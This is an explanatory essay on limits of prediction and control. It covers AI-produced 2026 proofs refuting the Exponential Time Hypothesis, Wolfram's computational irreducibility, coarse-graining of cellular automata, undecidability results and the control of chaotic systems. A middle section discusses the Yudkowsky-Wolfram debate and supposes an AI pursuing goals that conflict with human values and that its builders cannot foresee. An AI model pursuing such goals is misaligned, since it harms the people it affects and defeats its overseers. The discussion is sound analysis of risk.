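In October 2026, AI systems apparently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the field's main assumptions. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, and states that for some fixed number *c* above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* switches in 2 to the power *cn* steps. Hundreds of papers had used it to show how hard other problems must be.

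On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that would disprove the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic published another a few hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), each company says an internal model made the discovery on 16 October, and Anthropic says its model had no human input. Both algorithms count a puzzle's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any.

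Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, one cannot count the solutions for each rule separately and multiply. The method gets round this as follows:

1. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. When *T* is 0, this is the original puzzle.
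2. The number of solutions then becomes a formula in *T*, which here is 5 − 2*T*.
3. When *T* is 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The formula's graph is a straight line with a slope of −2. Going back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 along this line gives 5, the true count.

In a large puzzle the graph is a curve, and the algorithm has to calculate enough of its values and slopes to reconstruct it. The slopes take a lot of computation because they again involve switches from different parts of the puzzle. Most of the difficulty of the proof is in keeping the total amount of computation low enough.

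The number of steps in OpenAI's general result is about 2 to the power

*C* × *n* × ln(ln *n*) / √(ln *n*)

where *C* is a constant that the paper does not give. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, which is what refutes ETH. But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. Even if *C* were 1, a puzzle with 10⁸⁰ switches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, would still take about 2 to the power *n*/2.6 steps. Schöning's method from 1999 needs about 2 to the power *n*/2.4 starts, though it only looks for a solution and does not count them.

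Dias and Lima also worked out the constants in the proof of OpenAI's best result. For puzzles with only a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees that the algorithm beats trying every setting only if the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, and nobody could write down a puzzle that large. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type bring no gain on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. It also notes that both companies' papers plainly say the algorithms are not meant for use.

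The refutation therefore moved 3-SAT into an easier class, from exponential to slightly less than exponential, but did not help anyone solve a puzzle. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists other problems that would move to an easier class along with 3-SAT, including independent set. It reports no known improvement of this kind for several problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected to one another. None of these problems has moved into P.

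Most of the older hardness results need only small changes, although the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV, *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 can replace ETH in many proofs. This hypothesis rules out solving 3-SAT in 2 to the power *n*^0.99 steps, or with any other fixed power of *n* below 1, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map with *n* cities, ETH implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as *n*^0.5, and the weaker hypothesis still rules out *n*^0.49.

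Encryption also seems safe. According to Tamindir, Ryan Williams of MIT said that he asked OpenAI about this early on, and that the company had checked and was reasonably sure the result broke nothing.

Both companies released their proofs with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still enough to refute ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are leading an independent review, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their warning that nobody should take their involvement as certification. By November, Brunner and colleagues were treating ETH as false. On 28 November, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler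 refutation had appeared. If it is correct, the conclusion will no longer depend on the two companies' long proofs.

Gwern had listed this among the ways round a hardness barrier, since such barriers often rest on conjectures that experts believe but haven't proved. ETH shows that this can happen, and it should make people somewhat less sure of other conjectures, including P ≠ NP. However, not all experts had believed ETH. Williams had long doubted it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, whereas hardly any experts doubt that P ≠ NP.

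### Proofs as a search problem

Finding a proof is like solving a switch puzzle. A computer can quickly check a proof written out in full, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard. AI systems have nevertheless found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether the motion of a smoothly flowing fluid could break down, with speeds that grow without limit, and the proof concludes that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof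 into Lean.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to follow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

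In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, which accepted every step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that a person must still confirm that the statement at the top of the file matches the real problem.

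The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier-Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Two days later, nobody outside the team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Such announcements warrant some caution. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The 2026 proofs are much better supported because anyone can check them by running the Lean code.

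If the proofs are right, AI systems have solved some extremely hard instances of proof search, including some that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Proof search in general is as hard as before. The Navier-Stokes result does not provide a faster way to solve the equations either, so it does not improve weather forecasts. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could eventually lead to better models of turbulence, but mathematicians had not yet gained much understanding from OpenAI's proof.

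## Systems with no shortcut and questions with no algorithm

Solving a switch puzzle is slow because there are so many settings to search. Other processes follow a single path under a fixed rule, so there is nothing to search, but nobody knows how to find the result without working through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible.

### A row of cells

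Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule must give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight results as a binary number.

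Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first four steps are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

At step 1, for example, the middle cell and its left neighbour are both 1, so both conditions are true and the middle cell becomes 0 at step 2. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random as it continues.

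Rule 128 is much easier to predict. A cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a run of 1s loses one cell at each end every step. You can therefore work out, without running the automaton, that a run of 100 will shrink to 40 after 30 steps and vanish after 50.

Even if rule 30 has no such shortcut, a computer can predict it by computing every step. The first million steps involve about a trillion cells, and a machine that updated a billion cells a second would finish them in 17 minutes. Irreducibility prevents prediction only when the forecaster cannot calculate faster than the system runs.

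### Wolfram on what AI can do for science

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram asks whether AI could eventually answer every scientific question, and concludes "inevitably and firmly no". He regards everything that happens in nature as a computation, and predicting it as another. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that these computations all have the same upper limit of sophistication, whether a person, an AI or a storm carries them out. An AI therefore cannot systematically get ahead of nature, and for some questions it would have to do as much computation as the system it was predicting.

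Wolfram thinks science is possible because every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, or aspects we can predict with limited effort. AI may help find them. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram shares his vision for humanity's AI future* reports that he expects AI to notice many patterns people have missed, although irreducibility will put some predictions out of reach.

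Wolfram tested this by training a neural network on 32 million runs of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. The network saw the first half of a run and had to predict the rest. It usually predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and small mistakes spoiled everything that followed. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers. Wolfram says that better AI could succeed where his experiments failed, and might even change his overall conclusions.

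Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is an unproven hypothesis about how sophisticated computations can be, and it doesn't limit how fast they run. His argument therefore counts against a mind that can answer everything, but it allows for one that far exceeds people, especially if people have found only a few of the pockets of computational reducibility, where shortcuts exist.

In November 2024 Wolfram discussed AI for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who believes advanced AI would threaten human survival. According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that AI systems could develop goals that conflict with human values. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but questioned whether AI would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine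 Learning Street Talk]* (2024) notes that Wolfram is used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter too.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky seem to have had different abilities in mind. A hurricane may carry out far more computation than a chess program, but it doesn't pursue a goal. A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility although Yudkowsky's argument did not seem to depend on it. An AI that couldn't outrun irreducible processes could still be dangerous if it were better than people at achieving its goals. Irreducibility might even add to the danger, because the AI's builders might be unable to work out in advance what it would do.

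### Predicting an automaton in less detail

It is easier to suspect that a computation is irreducible than to prove it. Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no large shortcuts. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps, but no program can solve them in *n*² steps. These theorems do not show that rule 30 is irreducible, however. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th value in its middle column must take at least about *n* steps.

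In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition of irreducibility somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. Wolfram's claim that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on computer experiments. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one elementary rule, rule 110, that anyone had proved irreducible. Rule 110 can simulate any computer, so some questions about its long-term behaviour have no general algorithm.

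An irreducible system may still be predictable to someone who does not need every detail. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this by trying to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose how to summarise each block, for instance as 1 if all its cells are 1 and as 0 otherwise.
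3. Run the original rule for *N* steps on every possible group of three neighbouring blocks.
4. Check whether the summary of the middle block afterwards depends only on the three summaries at the start. If it does, the summaries follow a rule of their own, and one can run that rule instead. If not, try another summary or block size.

Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns. Under it, a cell becomes 1 if all three cells are 1, or if exactly one of its neighbours is 1 and the other two cells are 0. With blocks of three and the summary in step 2, it turns into the simple rule 128. One can check this by hand for a run of nine 1s:

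| Step of rule 146 | Cells | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Three steps of rule 146 change the summary from 01110 to 00100, as does one step of rule 128. The match is exact for any starting row.

But 000, 010 and 101 all look the same in the summary. If the starting row is random, one block in eight is all 1s. After three steps, the proportion falls to one in 512, and after six steps to one in 32,768. The summary soon consists almost entirely of 0s, while the cells underneath keep changing in a complicated way. Its predictions are perfectly accurate but contain very little information.

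Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents, found by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspected that they had only lacked the computing power to coarse-grain these rules, but they did not know. They also argued that as blocks get larger, a valid coarse-graining becomes almost certain to exist.

The figure of 240 makes the automata seem more predictable than they are, because it includes summaries that omit almost nothing or almost everything. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced rule 110 from 64 possible blocks to 63, which hardly simplifies it. In another reduction, they marked every block of five cells as 0 except 01010, which they marked as 1. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the summary is all 0s after the first step. It correctly predicts only that 01010 will never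 reappear. The survey *Prediction* (2010) nevertheless describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at the right level of detail.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to mark each of these blocks as 0 or 1, and they calculated that trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years. They did the search on a laptop with a method much like a SAT solver's and found 56 new reductions, but 32 of these only identify patterns that never occur. They found no reduction for any of the 16 rules that earlier searches had failed to coarse-grain, and nobody had a method for proving that a rule cannot be coarse-grained at any block size.

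Some summaries keep what people want to know. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two and record whether each block holds no cars, one or two. This summary can be used to predict where the jams will be, though it leaves out which cell a lone car occupies. But rule 184 is already fairly simple. The experiments show that a system can be irreducible in its details and still predictable at a large scale, but they don't show that the predictable part is usually the part people care about.

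### Why no program can solve the halting problem

A faster computer can always run an irreducible process further, but speed is no help with an undecidable question. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case, and the usual proof is short:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker that always answers correctly.
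2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks Checker whether that program would stop if given its own text.
3. If Checker answers "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If Checker answers "it never stops", Contrary stops at once.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker predicts that it stops, it runs forever, and if Checker predicts that it runs forever, it stops.

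Checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof applies to any AI that works by following a program, however intelligent it is.

The proof shows that every would-be Checker fails on some program, but a different one may handle that program easily. It does not identify a program that nobody could understand. A superintelligence could therefore settle far more cases than people can, though never all of them. The proof also does not apply when there is a deadline. One can find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

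### Motion that imitates a computer

Some physical systems can carry out any computation, so questions about their future can be undecidable, just as questions about programs can. The physicist Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that this is possible even for a single particle moving in three dimensions.

Turing's idealised computer reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. Moore proposed storing the tape in the particle's position, using two coordinates. The symbols to the right of the reading head become the digits of one binary number, say *x* = 0.101, and those to the left become the digits of another, say *y* = 0.011. Moving the head one place to the right takes the first digit from *x* and puts it at the front of *y*, which gives *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.1011. This stretches distances in one direction and squeezes them in the other, and suitable forces or mirrors can do the same to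 the paths of a moving particle. If a region of space represents "the program has stopped", no algorithm can decide for every starting position whether the particle will ever enter it.

This kind of unpredictability goes beyond chaos, because it would remain even if the forecaster knew the starting position exactly. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas showed that fluids can behave in a similar way, by constructing a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one with no friction, in which the path of a drifting speck can imitate any computer. The flow existed in a curved space they designed for the purpose. Three of them later found an example in ordinary space, but it required infinite energy. The Navier-Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in 2026 concerns a different question, whether a smooth flow can break down.

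These theorems have little bearing on real particles and fluids. They rule out a method that works for every starting position over unlimited time, but a computer can still forecast the next hour by simulating the motion. The constructions also need unlimited precision to store an endless tape. If the space were a metre wide and positions were meaningful only down to the Planck length, each number would have about 116 binary digits. There would then be at most about 7 × 10⁶⁹ possible tapes, so a machine with a limited number of states would eventually stop or repeat itself. The question would be decidable in principle by waiting to see which happened, though the wait might be hopelessly long. In practice, jostling by atoms would corrupt the digits long before the machine stopped or repeated itself. A disturbance the width of an atom affects about the 33rd digit, and 33 moves in the same direction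 would bring the error to the first digit.

### Limits that apply to every predictor

A trick like Contrary's also limits programs that learn to predict. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published this result in 2006. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, we can produce a sequence by running the program and always writing the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong at every step, however long it studies the sequence.

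The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to write the opposite of each prediction, so it is hardly longer than the predictor itself. A program that can learn to predict every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must therefore be roughly *n* bits long or longer, so a short program cannot learn to predict them all when *n* is large. AIXI has a short definition and is exempt from the theorem only because no computer can run it.

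Legg's theorem is compatible with a powerful predictor. A program of 100 gigabytes contains 800 billion bits, so the theorem allows it to learn every sequence with a description somewhat shorter than that. The sequences it must fail to predict are also very unusual, because producing them requires running a copy of the predictor and doing something other than what it predicts. The weather doesn't do that, but a human opponent with a copy of the program could.

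David Wolpert, who co-authored the original no free lunch theorem, proved a more general limit in 2008. It applies to any device inside the universe that answers questions about the universe, whether or not the device is a computer and whatever the laws of physics are. Suppose a machine shows a green light for "yes" and a red light for "no", and someone asks it whether its light is about to be red. If it shows green, it has said that the light would be red, which is false. If it shows red, it has said that the light would not be red, which is also false. Every such device therefore has at least one question it can't answer correctly, even in a universe without chaos.

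Wolpert regarded this as a refutation, in a limited sense, of Laplace's claim that a sufficiently well-informed intellect could predict everything. The result doesn't apply to an intellect outside the universe, but any AI we build will be inside it. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both predict each other perfectly if people can set them up independently. Otherwise, one could try to match the other's answer while the other tried to differ, and both would have to succeed, which is impossible. Two superintelligences therefore could not both predict each other perfectly. Still, a machine that can't predict its own red light might predict almost everything else that matters.

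### Are minds too complex for machines to match?

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe go much further than Wolfram, Legg or Wolpert. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), claim that no machine will ever have the general intelligence of a crow, let alone that of a person. They use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well with the problems in our surroundings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

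1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to make such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that AGI and an "intelligence explosion" are both impossible. They argue that a machine would at first need people's help to design ever better successors, and that only an AGI could persuade people to help. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but deny that anyone could use those laws to calculate what a brain will do.

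The third premise depends on what "predict" means. A computer can imitate a die without predicting what any real die will show next. Weather models keep producing realistic weather long after they stop matching the actual weather. Similarly, a machine that emulated a person would need to respond as sensibly as a person might, not to say exactly what a particular person was about to say. If "predict" means saying exactly what will happen, the third premise is false, but if it only means producing typical behaviour, the fourth premise is doubtful, because people already model some complex systems well enough to do that.

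The second premise is also doubtful. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world without a model of how grandmasters think. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI and reject them, but evolution produced human brains without a mathematical model, so it is at least possible to create an intelligent system without being able to predict it. Similarly, engineers train neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the network performs well, and they often cannot foresee what it will do.

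Landgrebe and Smith compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine. They say that getting round the obstacle would take a greater mathematical discovery than calculus, and that nobody is close to proposing one. The comparison is weak because nature contains billions of intelligent brains but no perpetual motion machines. The law that rules out perpetual motion has also passed every test, whereas their claim about complex systems rests largely on past failures to model them.

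Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master human language. In an endorsement of their book, the philosopher Ernie Lepore writes that every dialogue is different, so patterns learned from old dialogues never work in new ones. Recent AI systems provide a partial test of this claim. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of character, the judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. The patterns it had learned clearly worked in new conversations, though a short chat with a stranger is much easier than a long negotiation or a friendship.

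The mathematical proofs of 2026 are harder to dismiss as imitation, because experts had looked for some of them for decades without success. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is one of the "narrow lanes" where they had always expected AI to do well. They could also point to failures on unfamiliar material, such as the collapse in accuracy when Farhani Asl and colleagues tried their three-star programs on new data. Success in conversation or mathematics does not show that a machine matches people in general, so the record up to late 2026 does not refute Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion.

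It does undermine their argument for that conclusion. Nobody built these systems from a mathematical model that predicts what a human brain will do, yet they can hold conversations and find proofs that experts had failed to find. If some human abilities do not require such a model, Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason to think the others do.

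## Steering a system that cannot be predicted

Heninger calculated that nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces of an untouched pinball between three disks. Suppose a machine can nudge the ball after every bounce. Each bounce multiplies an error by between five and ten, unless the ball strikes at a very glancing angle. If the machine aims the ball to within a millimetre, the ball will be at most about a centimetre off course at the next disk, where the machine can correct it again. The machine could therefore keep the ball bouncing indefinitely, even with aiming errors of a millimetre, which is ten million times the width of an atom.

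People who think a superintelligence could get round chaos in this way like to quote a line attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* points out that the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote these words to describe a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. As Dyson remembered it, von Neumann expected computers to find the unstable parts of the atmosphere. Aircraft carrying smoke generators would then warm or cool the air there, and weather control would be routine by the 1960s.

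Dyson argued that von Neumann was wrong because a small push on a chaotic system only moves it from one chaotic motion to another. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) says this was the traditional view until 1990, when three researchers at the University of Maryland showed how small pushes could hold a chaotic system on a regular path.

### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

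A chaotic system usually has infinitely many periodic, or repeating, orbits. They are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the slightest error carries the system away. But the system keeps wandering back near each of them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, use these visits as follows:

1. Record the system's motion and look for stretches that almost repeat, which reveal the periodic orbits.
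2. Choose the orbit that gives the most useful behaviour.
3. Measure how quickly the system drifts away from this orbit, and how the orbit moves when one slightly changes some adjustable setting, such as a voltage.
4. Wait until the system happens to pass close to the orbit.
5. Measure the drift, and change the setting just enough to cancel it by the next pass. Repeat this on every pass.

Nobody needs to know the system's equations, because all the necessary quantities come from the recording.

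The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows how small the corrections can be. It starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

*r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

When *r* is 3.9, the sequence is chaotic. The simplest repeating orbit is a single value that the formula leaves unchanged, 1 − 1/*r*, or about 0.744. Near this value, each step multiplies the difference between *x* and the value by −1.9, so *x* switches sides and moves further away each time.

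Changing *r* also moves the next value of *x*, by about 0.19 times the change. If *x* is too high by 0.001, the next value will be too low by 0.0019. Raising *r* by 0.0019/0.19, or about 0.01, for one step cancels this almost exactly:

| Step | Drift if *r* stays at 3.9 | Drift with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −0.0019 | −0.000009 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | less than a billionth |
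| 7 | −0.09 | practically zero |

The corrections shrink along with the drift, so holding the system in place soon costs almost nothing.

The wait in step 4 can be long. If *r* may change by at most 0.01, control can begin only when *x* comes within 0.001 of the target. That would take about 500 steps on average if *x* visited all values between 0 and 1 equally often. For systems with two variables, Ott and colleagues derived a formula for how the wait depends on the largest correction allowed. In the example they tested, reducing that limit tenfold makes the average wait about 15 times longer.

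Noise is the other difficulty. When Ott and colleagues added random disturbances, the system stayed near the chosen orbit most of the time, but an unusually large disturbance occasionally knocked it away. It then moved chaotically until it came close enough to the orbit for the controller to recapture it.

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) lists laboratory experiments that controlled chaos in a vibrating metal ribbon, electronic circuits, lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart. It also explains that chaos can be useful to a controller because small corrections can hold a chaotic system on any of many different orbits, whereas a system that is not chaotic generally needs pushes about as large as the motion itself. Ott and colleagues suggest that engineers might build chaos into a machine that has to do several jobs.

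### Sending an old spacecraft to a comet

In 1978 NASA launched ISEE-3 to study the stream of particles from the Sun. It circled a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the pulls of the Earth and the Sun let a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. Such an orbit is unstable, with a Lyapunov time of three or four weeks. eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE (International Cometary Explorer) mission* reports that 15 small engine burns kept the craft there for nearly four years. The burns came 82 days apart on average and changed the craft's speed by only 30 metres per second in total.

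In June 1982 the craft had enough fuel left to change its speed by about 310 metres per second, roughly 1% of the Earth's speed around the Sun. Controllers began moving it towards the far side of the Earth that month, and NASA agreed in August to send it on to a comet. The craft made 15 more burns and flew past the Moon five times, the last time only about 120 kilometres above the surface. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

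Steering with the flybys took little fuel because a small change in where a craft passes the Moon greatly changes its direction afterwards. Suppose a craft approaches at a kilometre per second and passes at the same height as ISEE-3 did on its last flyby. A burn that changed its velocity by one millimetre per second ten days before the flyby would put it about 1,600 kilometres off course 100 days after the flyby. Without the Moon, the same burn would move it only about 10 kilometres.

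The controllers of ISEE-3, a spacecraft often given as an example of controlling the unpredictable, relied on excellent predictions. They knew the law of gravity and the positions of the Earth and Moon, and they could track the craft and correct its course between flybys. The craft's sensitivity to small course changes would also have magnified any errors in their aim.

In 2014 the craft came back near the Earth, and a private group tried to put it into a new orbit. The group knew what to do, starting with a burn to change the craft's velocity by 7 metres per second. But the gas that pushed fuel to the engines had run out, so the burn changed it by only about 0.15 metres per second, and the craft continued round the Sun.

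### What control requires

A controller has to sense and correct errors before they grow too large. Errors grow by only about 10% between corrections if it acts ten times per Lyapunov time, but 22,000-fold if it acts once every ten Lyapunov times. The controller therefore has to predict the system, but only as far ahead as the next correction. It also needs access to the system and enough force to cancel the error.

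A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can meet all these conditions. A tabletop one swinging vigorously has a Lyapunov time of somewhat more than a tenth of a second. A computer that adjusts a motor a thousand times a second can easily keep up, and robots can balance both arms upright. Shaking the pivot up and down fast enough can also hold the arms upright without any sensors, so speed can make up for a lack of intelligence.

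With three stars there is plenty of time to measure and calculate, but nobody has enough force to steer them. Even aiming all the light from a star like the Sun in one direction would take about 50 years to change the star's speed by a millimetre per second. Chaos would eventually magnify such a change, so a civilisation that could do this might steer the stars, but it would need enormous machines as well as intelligence.

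### Could anyone control the weather?

The atmosphere is harder to steer because the method of Ott and colleagues requires waiting for the system to come close to a chosen orbit, and the whole atmosphere almost never returns to nearly the same state. Forecasters would need an estimated 10³⁰ years of records to find a close match for today's weather, which suggests how long the wait might be. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues called the control of patterns in systems spread out over space an open question.

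One could instead give the atmosphere a small push early and let chaos magnify it. If disturbances double every day, a push made ten days ahead grows about a thousandfold, so a shift of 100 metres could become a shift of 100 kilometres in a storm's path. But errors in the forecaster's knowledge grow just as fast. If they start out ten times as large as the push, the storm's position will be uncertain by 1,000 kilometres. The push would still change the weather, but moving the storm 100 kilometres would barely change the odds that it hits a city, and nobody would know whether the push had helped.

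Repeated pushes work better, at least in simple models. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested them on three equations Lorenz published in 1963, whose solutions circle one of two centres and switch between them at irregular times. They made noisy observations of a simulated system, forecast whether it was about to switch, and nudged it if so. Nudges less than 3% as large as the typical observation error kept it circling the same centre. Combining many observations gave a better estimate of the system's state than any single observation could.

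The real atmosphere has far more than three variables, and it is harder to change than a simulation, which a program can alter anywhere. The American meteorologist Ross Hoffman and colleagues worked out how to move a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which struck Hawaii in 1992, about 100 kilometres off its path. Most of the temperature changes needed were a fraction of a degree, but they covered a large area around the storm, and nobody has a way to make them in the real atmosphere.

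Dyson was therefore wrong about chaotic systems in general but has so far been right about the weather. A superintelligence might do better if it had far more sensors and some means of heating or cooling large volumes of air. It would still have to intervene strongly enough, or often enough, to outweigh its measurement errors.

### Plans that work whatever happens

People can sometimes limit the harm a system does without predicting or controlling it. A town can reduce hurricane damage by building away from the coast, even if nobody knows when the next hurricane will come.

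Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry, and both are equally likely:

| Crop | Profit in a dry summer | Profit in a wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 70 | 70 |

A farmer with a perfect forecast would grow crop A before dry summers and crop B before wet ones, and earn 100 every year. Without a forecast, A and B each earn 55 a year on average, but crop C always earns 70. The forecast is therefore worth 45 a year if C does not exist and 30 if it does. A superintelligence that could not forecast the summer might still breed a crop that earned 90 in any weather. Limits on prediction do not limit this kind of improvement, although a robust plan, such as growing C, can earn less than perfect foresight would.

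### Does avoiding chaos concede the point?

Skilled pinball players avoid chaos where they can. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger himself describes this strategy and treats it as support for his argument. He says players stay away from the disks because they cannot predict what the ball will do there, so chaos does limit their abilities.

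He is right that the bounces of an untouched ball can be predicted only up to a limit. But he also claims that people cannot plan to perform consistently well when they cannot predict what will happen, and good players do this on a partly chaotic machine. One critic of his essay says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. If so, the limit of 12 bounces has almost no effect on their scores.

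Avoiding chaos works only if there is a safe route to the goal. On some pinball machines, a ramp releases extra balls after a player has used it a few times, and Heninger guesses that designers do this to bring back the chaos. A human could likewise try to force a stronger opponent into situations that neither can predict. A farmer can choose a hardier crop, but it will still be exposed to the weather.

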